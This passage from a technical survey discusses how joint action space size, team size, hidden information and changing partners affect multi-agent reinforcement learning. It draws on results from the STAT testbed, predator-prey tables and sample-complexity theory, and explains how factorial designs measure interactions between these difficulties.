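VDN and QMIX also keep one value per individual action, and MAPPO's critic estimates only the value of the state, so none of them has to list the joint actions.

Storing fewer values does not shorten the search for a good joint action, though. Suppose the team earns a reward for only one joint action. Agents that choose at random find it about once in 279,936 attempts, whatever they store. If each agent instead earns the team a point for its own correct action, the agents can search separately and the number of joint actions hardly matters. How much harder a large joint action space makes the task therefore depends on the reward as well as the learner.

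A central learner can also avoid listing joint actions by choosing for one agent at a time. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025) train a "supervisor" that does this while tracking the actions it has already assigned. Six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions, but the supervisor chooses among only five at a time. The number of states grows instead, because each state of the original task now comes with 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 partial assignments. A table with five values for each of these would have 19,530 entries per original state, compared with 15,625 for a joint learner. The method saves effort only if a neural network can generalise across similar partial assignments. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia expect this to work because deep reinforcement learning handles many states better than many actions.

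### Ways to enlarge the action space

An experimenter has several ways to add actions, and most of them change something else too.

| Change | Effect on the best return | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every action equally often | None | Each copy gets less data |
| Copy only one action | None | Random exploration favours that action |
| Add actions that do nothing | None if agents could already wait | Random agents waste more steps |
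| Use a finer grid of movements | May rise | Agents gain more precise control |
| Remove the mask of impossible actions | May fall | Agents lose the information in the mask |
| Add targets | Usually changes | The team has more work and can earn more |
| Add agents | Usually changes | The team has more capacity and more exploration noise |

Copying every action the same number of times is the cleanest of these. If the experimenter duplicates each of the seven agents' six actions, the independent learners store 84 values per state in total, and the joint learner stores 12⁷, or about 35.8 million. The joint learner's count is 128 times as large as before, but the single rewarded joint action also has 128 versions. A random team therefore finds it as often as before, so any drop in performance comes from having to estimate more values.

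Giving each agent six actions that do nothing also brings it to 12 actions, but makes the rewarded joint action 128 times rarer. This variant measures the combined difficulty of searching longer and estimating more values. Running both variants would show how much each difficulty contributes.

Even equal copying has a side effect on algorithms with an entropy bonus, a small reward for acting unpredictably. Duplicating every action raises the maximum bonus by the same amount at each step, which can lead an agent to prolong an episode it could have finished.

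### Experiments with redundant actions

Copying only one action tests something different, because it makes random exploration favour that action. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) describes an experiment in which a single agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and has to reach the top left. The agent has n versions of the action "right". If there is only one of each other move, an agent that picks actions uniformly goes right, away from the goal, 25 per cent of the time at n = 1 and 91 per cent at n = 32.

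An entropy bonus makes this worse because it rewards the agent for spreading its choices evenly over the copies. Baram and colleagues replace it with a bonus for reaching varied next states, which in effect counts all versions of "right" as one action. They call this correction crucial when there are redundant actions. But the size of the gain is not a measure of how much harder learning becomes with more actions, since much of the gain probably comes from removing the bias towards the right.

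*No Prior Mask* (Zhong, Yang and Zhao, 2023) uses the same kind of task with n = 1, 8, 16 and 32, and a maze with 16, 64 or 256 actions. Its agent first learns which actions have the same effect in a given state, then ignores all but one action in each group of equivalent actions. It did better than the comparison methods.

They also prove a limit on what an agent can lose by merging similar actions. If ε measures how much the actions differ in their effect on the next state, the loss is at most

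γ r √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where r is the largest reward per step. For exact copies ε is zero, so merging them costs nothing. For near-copies the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, r = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 140, although no policy can earn more than 100. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that the extra actions on a finer grid are redundant just because neighbouring actions look alike over one step.

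Zhong and colleagues report that masking unavailable actions in the video game Honor of Kings cut training time from 80 hours to 65. That saving may overstate how much the extra actions slow training, since a mask can also give agents information about their surroundings, as it did in the StarCraft experiments without observations.

The four-room tests involve one agent, but the same change would be easy to make in the penalty game. Giving each agent two or four copies of each action would raise the number of joint actions from 9 to 36 or 144. The best return would still be 250, and each action would still have the same average payoff against a random partner. A drop in performance at a fixed penalty k would be good evidence that the number of actions matters in itself.

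### The Spatial Task Allocation Testbed

The largest set of controlled comparisons of team size and task count comes from the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), which Cardei and colleagues built to study how agents divide up work. Agents travel across a grid and carry out tasks, under these rules:

1. A free agent chooses one of the tasks that nobody has taken or completed.
2. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a timestep.
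3. The agent travels to its task and works there for a fixed number of steps. It cannot change its mind.
4. The agent then becomes free to choose again.

Every agent sees the full state and never has to find a path or avoid collisions, so the agents mainly have to decide who does what. If n free agents each choose among m available tasks, they have mⁿ joint choices. With 12 tasks, three agents have 12³ = 1,728 joint choices and five have 12⁵ = 248,832.

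These numbers apply only to the first step, when every agent is free. Later, agents often finish at different times, so one may choose alone. If seven tasks remain, that agent has seven options and no other agent's choice to clash with. The first-step count therefore overstates the size of most decisions in an episode.

The nine configurations form pairs that differ only in area, tasks or agents. The table gives MAPPO's results. Throughput is the number of tasks completed per timestep. Conflicts are the average number of tasks per timestep that more than one agent chose, counting only timesteps when at least one agent was choosing.

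| Agents | Tasks | Grid | Joint choices at the start | Return | Throughput | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 × 3 | 216 | 215.2 | 0.502 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 × 6 | 216 | 199.6 | 0.335 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 1,728 | 512.9 | 0.408 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 248,832 | 507.4 | 0.557 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 × 15 | 9.8 million | 1,290.5 | 0.330 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 9.8 million | 845.7 | 0.174 | 0.089 |
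| 5 | 50 | 50 × 30 | 312.5 million | 2,700.7 | 0.191 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 × 30 | 10 billion | 5,974.0 | 0.197 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 3.8 trillion | 907.7 | 0.265 | 0.181 |

Enlarging the grid leaves the number of joint choices unchanged, but return and throughput fell for every method. Going from 25 × 15 to 50 × 30 lowered MAPPO's return by 34 per cent. Conflicts did not change significantly for any method between the two small grids, but fell for all eight methods between the two large ones. Longer journeys probably spread out the times when agents become free.

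Raising the number of tasks from 25 to 100 multiplies the starting number of joint choices by 1,024, yet MAPPO's conflicts fell by two thirds. This may be because agents are less likely to choose the same task when there are more to choose from. If five agents choose at random, at least two will pick the same task 35 per cent of the time with 25 tasks, but only 10 per cent with 100. A larger joint action space can therefore make coordination easier. The total number of conflicts still tended to rise, because more tasks require more decisions. Return cannot show whether the problem became harder, because each task adds reward and later tasks earn a growing bonus.

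If agents choose among 12 tasks at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one rises from 24 per cent with three agents to 62 per cent with five. Conflicts rose significantly for seven of the eight methods that could run with five agents, and agents lost more timesteps to conflicts under all eight. Throughput also rose for all eight, but by less than the 67 per cent increase in team size. MAPPO's rose by 37 per cent.

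The larger team finished sooner but earned a significantly lower return with four of the methods, including MAPPO. This is probably due in large part to the reward rule, under which each agent loses one point per timestep unless it completes a task. With MAPPO, three agents took about 29 steps (88 agent-steps in total), while five took about 22 (108 agent-steps), so the larger team lost roughly 20 more points in penalties.

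Cardei and colleagues tuned the Q-learning methods separately for small, medium and large problems, so some learning settings also differed in this comparison. QMIX and IQL reduced their exploration over 40 per cent of training with five agents, instead of 20 per cent with three. MAPPO kept the same settings and still had more conflicts with five agents, so tuning cannot explain the whole increase.

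In STAT, a deep Q-network with an output for every joint action trained at 327 timesteps per second with three agents and six tasks on the 10 × 6 grid, and at 164 with 12 tasks. It was infeasible to run with five agents. A factorised version, which controls all the agents centrally without listing their joint actions, ran at about 700 timesteps per second in both three-agent cases and could handle all nine configurations. In the three configurations that the full network could run, its return was within 2 per cent of the best. The number of joint actions therefore made the full network too computationally demanding to run before it reduced the return much.

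### Teams with similar returns and different conflicts

Cardei and colleagues argue that return does not show how well agents coordinate. They compared every pair of methods within each configuration, 276 pairs in all. In 121 of these, the two methods' returns were within 1 per cent. Yet in 38 of the 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many timesteps per decision to conflicts ("forced idle") as the other's. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in forced idle or conflicts.

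Not all of the pairs are independent evidence. MAPPO and IPPO have identical printed results in seven of the nine configurations, probably because both critics receive the same information when every agent sees the full state.

The differences in conflicts are real, but they barely affect return because a conflict wastes little time in this task. With five agents and 25 tasks on the largest grid, IQL had 0.328 idle agents per decision and the factorised network had 0.099, while their returns differed by 0.4 per cent. At least one agent gets a task at every decision, so an episode has at most 25 decisions. IQL's team therefore lost at most about eight of roughly 720 agent-steps to conflicts.

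A test with an explicit penalty fits this explanation. Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, with a one-point penalty for each agent that lost a conflict. The conflict rate fell by 22.4 per cent for the factorised network, 11.7 per cent for QMIX and 3.8 per cent for IQL. The return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 per cent for all three.

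Process measures like these still help show what a change to a task did, but they need to be read alongside results. In the Robotic Warehouse with four robots on the larger map, MAPPO's robots blocked one another on only 0.16 per cent of their attempts to move forward, against 2.27 per cent for IPPO's. But they also made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.71, and robots that hardly work rarely get in each other's way. Two measures can also be nearly the same. In STAT, the average number of different tasks each agent takes on is almost exactly the throughput divided by the number of agents.

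### How many samples a joint action space requires

Theorists have worked out how much experience agents need to learn an approximate equilibrium as the number of joint actions grows. Their results mostly concern Markov games with S states, H steps per episode and Aᵢ actions for agent i. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by deviating.

The most direct method estimates what happens after every joint action in every state, then calculates an equilibrium of the estimated game. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the number of samples it needs, leaving out logarithmic factors, as

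S H⁴ (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε².

The number of joint actions is the product of the number of actions available to each agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method has to sample every joint action, including those no sensible team would use.

In *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), each agent stores one value per state and step, and none for joint actions. To choose an action, the agent runs a bandit algorithm in each state. The algorithm guarantees low regret even if an adversary sets the rewards, so the guarantee still holds when the other agents change their behaviour. Each agent needs to see only the state, its own action and its own reward. The team needs about H⁵ S A / ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any one agent has, not the product of all the agents' action counts.

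The agents generally reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in this way. In a CCE, the agents may coordinate through shared random numbers, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore them and follow its own policy. In the matching game, for example, two agents could both play L if a shared coin lands heads and R if it lands tails. They would always earn 1, while an agent that ignored the coin would earn 0.5 on average. A correlated equilibrium (CE) is stricter, because no agent can gain even by deviating after it learns which action it is supposed to play.

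The table compares the results for seven agents with six actions each. The last column shows only the part of each formula that depends on the number of actions.

| Method | What it finds | Depends on | Seven agents, six actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the whole game | Nash equilibrium or CCE | Product of the Aᵢ | 279,936 |
| Q-FTRL, which samples selectively from a simulator | CCE | Sum of the Aᵢ | 42 |
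| V-learning | CCE | Largest Aᵢ | 6 |
| V-learning with a stricter bandit algorithm | CE | Largest Aᵢ, squared | 36 |

In the worst case, no method can scale better than with the largest Aᵢ. Chen and colleagues conjecture that some method can reach this limit without V-learning's extra dependence on episode length. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives bounds of the same form as V-learning's for CCE and CE.

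For Nash equilibria, where agents choose independently, exponential growth in the number of samples is sometimes unavoidable. V-learning finds these equilibria in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. But *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites earlier proofs that with many players and conflicting interests, any algorithm needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. This is true even if the game has one step, the payoffs contain no noise and each player has only two actions.

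Teams with a shared reward are an exception. They are Markov potential games, and Song and colleagues give an algorithm for such games that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of samples that grows with the sum of the Aᵢ. However, the equilibrium it finds may be a poor one for the team.

Suppose 20 agents have two actions each and earn 1 for one of their 1,048,576 joint actions and 0 for the rest. Any joint action with at least two wrong choices is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can get the reward by changing only its own action. An algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium almost immediately and earn nothing. Any algorithm has to try about half a million joint actions on average to find the reward. V-learning and related algorithms avoid needing exponentially many samples by seeking an equilibrium instead of the best joint policy.

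*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends these results to learners that approximate their values with general functions instead of storing a table. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends them to agents that prepare for the worst case within a range of possible transitions. The number of samples Wang's agents need also depends only on the largest Aᵢ, but it grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four.

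An algorithm that needs few samples can still be slow to run. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) proves, under a standard complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an accurate sparse CCE, one that mixes only a limited number of joint policies.

### Extra agents as extra capacity

More agents can do more work, so a larger team does not necessarily make a task harder. In STAT, going from five agents to nine on the largest grid raised the return of all eight methods, even though the number of joint choices at the start grew by a factor of about 390,000. But in SMACv2, where a larger team also faces a larger enemy army, Ellis and colleagues saw no clear trend with team size.

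Very large teams can even be easier to plan for. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) studies identical agents that affect one another only through the distribution of states across the whole population. A planner can therefore use that distribution instead of tracking each agent, and the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N agents, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 divides it by ten. This does not mean that each agent receives more reward in a larger team. The approximation also would not help in the 20-agent example, where one wrong choice loses the whole reward.

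An experiment could separate team size from capacity by adding dummy agents whose actions have no effect and hiding them from the real agents. The best return then stays the same while the number of joint actions grows. Fully independent learners should do as well as before, so any drop in performance for a joint learner or for QMIX would come from handling the extra actions.

The other design keeps the joint actions fixed and changes how many agents share them. For example, a robot with six motors, each of which can turn either way, has 64 joint actions. One agent could control all six motors, or two agents could control three each, three agents two each, or six agents one each. If every agent sees the full state, the best possible return is the same in all four versions because the robot has not changed. Independent learners would need 64, 16, 12 and 12 values per state in total, so by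 that measure adding agents never makes the task larger. If their return still fell as agents were added, neither the number of joint actions nor the best possible return could explain it, and the likely causes would be non-stationarity and coordination.

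## Why separate effects do not add up or carry over

Researchers may not be able to fully separate the difficulties, because the definitions overlap and some changes to a task affect several difficulties at once. For example, dividing a robot's six motors among more agents keeps the joint actions fixed but changes both non-stationarity and coordination. The losses measured for individual difficulties also may not sum to the loss when those difficulties occur together, and a result from a small variant may not hold on a larger task or with another algorithm.

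### Changing partners as hidden information

Suppose the learner in the matching game could see its partner's current probability of playing L. It could learn to play L whenever that probability is above 0.5, and this rule would stay correct as the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.2. The partner's policy would still change, but the learner would now observe it as part of the state. On this view, much of what researchers call non-stationarity is partial observability of the partners' policies.

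Foerster and colleagues make this argument when they point out that an agent's Q-function would become stationary if it took the other agents' policies as an input. The agent would then have to learn values for far more situations, so they used a short fingerprint instead. Garrido-Merchán proves that if a partner follows a fixed rule but has a memory the learner cannot see, the learner faces a single-agent problem in which that memory is hidden state. This also covers a partner that learns, if its memory includes its network weights and stored experience and the fixed rule is its learning algorithm. In *Forager*, a single-agent testbed, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) likewise call changing rewards a form of partial observability, because the agent cannot see what drives the changes.

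The argument is formally correct, but the two difficulties are still not interchangeable in an experiment. An agent in OvercookedV2 encounters the same hidden recipes repeatedly, whereas a partner usually passes through each stage of its learning only once. Even if the agent could read the partner's weights, it would have little chance to reuse what it learned about them, unless similar weights led to similar behaviour. An experimenter can also change each difficulty separately, by freezing the partner while the recipe stays hidden or by showing the recipe while the partner keeps changing.

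Tessera and colleagues defend a related separation, between hidden facts about the environment and hidden information held by teammates. They note that their tests for the two often pick out different scenarios. The counts for each suite imply that 12 of the 37 scenarios passed both tests, 4 showed only a benefit from memory, 14 showed only private information flow, and 7 showed neither. With these pass rates, about 11 scenarios would pass both tests even if the tests were unrelated. An overlap this close to chance fits two distinct difficulties, but it also fits a private-information test that mostly measures noise, and the true value of what that test estimates should be zero in every scenario.

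### Telling agents how far training has come

A more direct test of the overlap argument is to give agents information about the learning process itself. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) runs this test with 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Each agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D. Defecting earns D more reward than cooperating, whatever the neighbour does. But the rewards of any pair add up to the number of cooperators in it, so the population's average reward equals the share of cooperative actions.

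All the agents share one Q-network. Its input is an agent's last action and those of its four neighbours, with no information about how far training has progressed. A temperature setting controls how randomly the agents act, and it falls linearly over 95,000 training steps. Weng and Lee then stop the learning and measure cooperation for 5,000 steps. They do this with 30 seeds at each of several exploration levels, and then add one or two numbers to the network's input.

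| Information added | Cooperation as the exploration level rose |
|---|---|
| None | Fell steadily |
| Current temperature | Slightly higher than with nothing added, but lower at high exploration |
| Training progress | Much higher at some intermediate levels, then fell sharply |
| Both | Stayed stable or rose slightly |

Weng and Lee conclude that cooperation collapses largely because the agents cannot observe how learning is changing the population. They call the extra inputs "a diagnostic, not a solution", because all the agents still depend on one network.

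The experiment supports the overlap argument less strongly than this suggests. Because the temperature falls linearly, an agent can use it to work out how far training has progressed. The second number therefore adds no new information within a run, yet including it greatly changed the result. The benefit must depend partly on how easily the network can use its inputs.

The extra inputs also cannot have helped much by distinguishing old data from new, as the fingerprint did in StarCraft. The replay buffer holds 90,000 records and the agents produce 900 per step, so it covers only the last 100 steps, during which the temperature barely changes. The result may not apply to agents with separate networks either. When all agents share one policy, the stage of training predicts the neighbours' behaviour fairly well, but separate agents may learn at different speeds.

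### What a central controller changes

Some changes to a task or algorithm affect several difficulties at once, even when each difficulty is clearly defined. For example, if one controller chooses every agent's action, no teammate learns separately and no agent has to guess what a teammate will do. This removes the non-stationarity within the team and the coordination problem, but the controller has to choose among all the joint actions.

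The controller needs even more computation when agents see different things. If it receives all the observations, the task no longer includes the difficulty of divided information. Otherwise, it has to choose a rule for each agent that assigns an action to every possible observation. For two robots with four actions and three possible observations each, there are 4³ = 64 rules per robot and 4,096 combinations, compared with 16 joint actions. Garrido-Merchán notes that all the exact ways of turning a decentralised problem into a single-agent one involve this exponential growth.

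Comparisons between two algorithms can be just as hard to interpret. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares QMIX and IQL on a task where charging stations decide whether to accept electric vehicles. IQL's acceptance rate is 21.6 percentage points lower, which the paper attributes mainly to stations not seeing free capacity elsewhere, but also to the other stations' changing policies. Either could be responsible, and so could QMIX's shared training signal. In standard QMIX, however, stations see no more than IQL's stations do when they make a decision, so hidden information at that moment would not explain the gap.

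Atif, Atif and colleagues break the difference between independent and central learning into smaller steps. In their task, two predators chase two prey, and each agent has five actions. They use four methods, all of which store values in tables rather than neural networks.

| Method | Values per state | Reward used for learning | How the agents act |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 5 per agent | Own | Each takes its own best action |
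| IQL with team reward | 5 per agent | Team total | Each takes its own best action |
| Central Q-learning | 25 per team | Team total | Each averages over its partner's actions |
| Joint-execution central Q-learning | 25 per team | Team total | Both take the best joint action |

Only the last method removes the coordination problem. Ordinary central Q-learning stores joint values, but its agents still choose separately. The opposing team keeps learning under every method, so some non-stationarity remains.

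Atif and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 episodes on 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, with ten seeds per condition. They varied whether the predators or the prey were faster and whether movement used up stamina, and tried all four pairings of IQL and central Q-learning. Central Q-learning did significantly worse than IQL in 46 of 48 comparisons. Predators using it needed up to 18.2 more steps to make two captures, and prey using it survived up to 24.4 fewer steps.

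The intermediate methods help explain why. On the small grid with equal speeds, switching both teams from IQL to central Q-learning lengthened episodes by 7.6 steps. The team reward accounted for 3.3 of those steps and the joint table for the other 4.3. But on the larger grid, the joint table made no measurable difference in five of the six settings.

Joint execution clearly helped in only one setting, the small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, where it cut capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the larger grid, it was 6 to 15 per cent slower than ordinary central Q-learning in every setting, probably because of a lack of experience. The small grid has about 280,000 states and the larger one 11.3 million, so the central learner's table grows from 7 million values to 283 million. In 80 to 94 per cent of state visits on the larger grid, joint-execution predators had never tried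 their supposedly best joint action, compared with 14 to 27 per cent on the small grid.

Atif and colleagues argue that tables make it possible to trace a difference to the learning method, because no neural network has to generalise between states. But they trust such a comparison only if the agents beat random play, the researchers measure how much of the state and action space the agents tried, and all methods break ties in the same way. On the larger grid, the agents beat random play while still choosing mostly among untried actions. With equal speeds, central learning was 5.5 steps slower under the usual tie-breaking rules, but 5.6 steps faster when both methods broke ties at random.

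They also acknowledge that one predator can capture prey alone, so the task never requires teamwork, and that two grid sizes do not establish a trend. They expect exact ties to matter less with neural networks, but think that lack of experience with joint actions may still matter. The study is therefore good evidence about what went wrong in these tables, but it does not establish whether central control helps when a team must cooperate.

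### Losses that do not add up

Even if each change affected only one difficulty, the separate losses might not explain the loss on the full task. Suppose an algorithm earns these returns on four versions of a task:

| | Fixed partners | Learning partners |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden information | 8 | 3 |

Hidden information alone causes a loss of 2 points and learning partners alone cause a loss of 1, but together they cause a loss of 7. The separate losses add up to only 3. The remaining 4 points are the interaction effect, which is the combined loss minus the sum of the losses each difficulty causes alone.

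The effect of hiding information depends on the partners. It lowers the score by 10 − 8 = 2 points with fixed partners and by 9 − 3 = 6 points with learning partners. Similarly, switching from fixed to learning partners lowers the score by 1 point with full information and by 5 with hidden information. Starting from the hardest version, revealing the information would gain 6 points and switching to fixed partners would gain 5. These gains add up to 11, although the hardest version scores only 7 points below the easiest, because each gain includes the 4 points that are lost only when both difficulties are present.

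In the coin game, for example, two difficulties cause a loss only when they occur together. If agent 2 sees the coin, the team can earn 1 even if agent 1 keeps changing the meaning of the flag. If only agent 1 sees the coin but the flag's meaning stays fixed, agent 2 can learn the meaning, and the team can still earn 1. But if the coin is hidden from agent 2 and the meaning changes before agent 2 can learn it, the team earns about 0.5. The whole loss is therefore an interaction effect.

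A similar pattern appears in the game with a safe and a risky route that Matignon and colleagues used. They tested a penalty of 100 and random rewards, both separately and together. Their results imply the following losses in the percentage of successful trials:

| Algorithm | Penalty alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Q-learning | 94 | 0 | 88 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 0 | 100 | 100 |
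| Hysteretic Q-learning | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| WoLF-PHC | 92 | 0 | 86 |

The entire 61-point loss for hysteretic Q-learning comes from the combination of difficulties, while for distributed Q-learning the separate losses add up exactly to the combined loss. An interaction measured with one algorithm therefore does not necessarily apply to another, even on the same task.

Weng and Lee found a strong interaction between exploration and the payoff for defecting. At low exploration, cooperation stayed high even when defection had a higher payoff, but at higher exploration levels it fell quickly as that payoff rose.

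The apparent size of an interaction also depends on whether losses are measured in absolute or proportional terms. Suppose an easy task gives a return of 100, one difficulty reduces it to 50, another reduces it to 40, and both together reduce it to 20. The separate losses add up to 110, more than the actual loss of 80. But the first difficulty halves the return whether or not the second is present, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. In the earlier example, multiplying the proportions would predict a return of 10 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2, but the actual return is 3, so there is an interaction in proportional terms too.

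An effect can also be hidden when performance is already near its lower limit. When Weng and Lee added long-range connections to the grid, cooperation was low at every exploration level, so exploration seemed to do little harm because there was little cooperation to lose. The same problem affects their comparison between one shared network and ten separate networks for randomly chosen groups of 90 agents. High exploration did less damage with separate networks, but those agents cooperated much less to begin with. Weng and Lee defined collapse as cooperation below 55 per cent for the shared network and below 15 per cent for the groups.

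### Crossing the difficulties

An experimenter can measure interactions with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the difficulties. The average cost of hidden information in the example is

½ [(10 − 8) + (9 − 3)] = 4,

and the average cost of learning partners is ½ [(10 − 9) + (8 − 3)] = 3. The interaction, as a change in return, is

3 − 8 − 9 + 10 = −4.

*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) uses the same formulas to calculate separately how much profit a firm gains from learned pricing, from learned restocking, and from combining the two.

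The average losses of 4 and 3 add up to the full loss of 7 only because the averages split the interaction equally. Someone who can fix just one difficulty in the hardest version needs the figures of 6 and 5 instead. Reporting all four returns is safer because readers can then calculate whichever comparison they need.

With more than two difficulties, these averages may not add up to the total loss. Suppose a loss of 12 appears only when three difficulties are all present. Adding any one difficulty then causes the loss in only one of the four combinations of the other two, so its average effect is 3, and the three averages add up to 9. The Shapley value instead averages the loss added by each difficulty over every order in which the three can be introduced. Each difficulty comes last in a third of the orders, so its share is 4, and the shares add up to 12. Shapley values always add up to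 the full loss, but they still divide the interaction by convention.

The number of versions doubles with each new difficulty, so four difficulties require 16 versions, or 160 training runs per algorithm at ten seeds per version. Interactions are also harder to measure than single losses. If the four versions in a two-by-two design are equally noisy and their runs are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.4 times that of a single loss, so reaching the same precision takes twice as many runs per version.

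Statisticians often save effort by running only some of the combinations. With four difficulties, a standard half-sized design uses eight of the sixteen possible versions. But the results could then fail to separate, for example, the interaction between hidden information and learning partners from the interaction between the other two difficulties. This makes the design a poor choice when interactions are the main concern.

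Some combinations of variants are also impossible or meaningless. For example, a team with a single controller has no separately learning teammates for an experimenter to freeze. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested language-model agents in PARTNR, a set of simulated household tasks. It varied how much the agents saw and whether they exchanged what they knew about objects when they met. Combining full sight with exchange was meaningless because the agents had nothing left to exchange.

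In one comparison, hidden information affected the number of steps agents needed but not their success rate. Agents running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in 76.9 per cent of tasks both when they saw everything and when they had partial sight and exchanged information. They needed 1,742 steps with full sight and 3,041 with partial sight.

Studies that vary other factors together also find interactions. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn 20 kitchen tasks in sequence, tested IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO with full and partial sight. Partial sight reduced the number of soups agents delivered, but switching from a basic neural network to a convolutional one, which is better at recognising local patterns, recovered most of the loss. In larger kitchens, agents with partial sight and the convolutional network outperformed agents with full sight and the basic one.

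Hiding information cannot raise the best possible return, so the agents with the full view must have fallen well short of it. The partial view is also centred on the agent and turns with it, so the variant changes how information is arranged as well as how much the agent receives. The convolutional network may benefit from that arrangement.

*TeamGym* (2026) varied how information was distributed among language-model agents and how they discussed it. The effect of giving pairs of agents some information in common clearly depended on the discussion format when agents had only partial information, but much less so when every agent had the full context. Even with roughly 50,000 observations in each condition, two interactions were distinguishable from zero in one analysis but not in another, which suggests that a study with five seeds can show little about small interactions.

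*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) varied the diversity of training environments and training partners, using matched training sets across settings so that an unusually easy set of environments would not be mistaken for an effect of the partners. Existing testbeds would allow similar designs for the difficulties considered here. Cardei and colleagues suggest adding partial observability to STAT, which would let researchers test combinations of partial observability and team size.

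### Results on other tasks and with other algorithms

Even a complete factorial experiment describes only the task and algorithms tested. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) gave an early warning of this. It compared several algorithms on four tasks, using five seeds and default hyperparameters. The algorithms included DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and each agent ran it independently. The study also compared versions of two algorithms with and without recurrent networks. Two of the tasks were cooperative: Simple Reference, where each agent knows only the other's target, and a two-player version of the video game Space Invaders.

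| Algorithm | Effect of memory in Simple Reference | Effect of memory in Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Large improvement | Worse |
| MAPPO | Little difference | Much worse |

On Simple Reference, memory appeared to matter a great deal for DQN but hardly at all for MAPPO, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of memory's importance. Lee and colleagues suggest that MAPPO needed memory less because its critic received both agents' observations, though the critic is used only during training.

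Later work did not reproduce even the MAPPO result on Simple Reference. Tessera and colleagues found that memory significantly raised MAPPO's return on this task. They tuned the hyperparameters and gave each agent its own network, whereas Lee and colleagues used default settings and a shared network. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the effect of memory may not carry over from one study to another even when the task and algorithm have the same names.

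The recurrent networks also complicate the ranking of algorithms in Space Invaders. QMIX and two other multi-agent methods did relatively poorly there, but all three used recurrent networks, which had hurt both DQN and MAPPO. Their low scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well they handle teammates. On the same task, Lee and colleagues found that replacing individual rewards with a team reward made little difference. This might not hold in tasks where agents depend more on one another, because the players in Space Invaders can shoot aliens without coordinating.

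Testing a difficulty in isolation can also lead researchers to the wrong remedy. Tang and colleagues note that researchers studying agents that must keep learning have mostly added hidden changes to otherwise fully observable tasks. These researchers developed methods that keep a network able to learn, for example by regularising its weights. In Forager, a single agent with limited sight collects mushrooms in a grid world. Some of those methods reduced the loss of learning ability there, but they did not solve the problem of hidden information, and giving the agent memory helped more.

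Some findings do carry over. Weng and Lee found the same decline in cooperation on grids of 900, 1,600 and 2,500 agents, but each agent always had four neighbours, so the larger populations barely changed what an individual agent had to learn. By contrast, moving from a 5 × 5 to an 8 × 8 grid reversed the benefit of joint execution in the predator-prey task. Atif and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by de Kock and colleagues in which a central controller found better solutions than independent learners when it had plenty of experience, but lost this advantage in larger settings. Whether a result carries over probably depends on whether the larger task changes the conditions behind it, such as how often agents try each joint action.

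*Quantum Frog* (2026) studies how one feature of a game's timing affects cooperation on a fully visible 8 × 8 grid, and notes a similar limit, that difficulty may grow differently on larger grids. Results for its independent Q-learners varied widely between seeds, although the best runs occasionally matched MAPPO. An average over seeds would not show whether the learners usually found mediocre policies or sometimes found good ones, and those two problems could respond differently to a larger grid.

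### What a small test can refute

A small test can be useful even if it does not predict performance on large tasks. For example, one failure in a well-run test on the climbing game refutes the claim that an algorithm always finds the best plan in fully observed team games. A success there would not prove the claim, because the algorithm could still fail in other games.

Atif and colleagues used their small grids in this way. Before measuring coordination, they recorded a prediction, based on earlier work on collaborative hunting, that predators would coordinate more when they were slower than their prey. On the 5 × 5 grid, the predators instead caught prey together least often when the prey were faster. Slower predators therefore do not always coordinate more, but the earlier finding may still hold for the tasks and algorithms that produced it.

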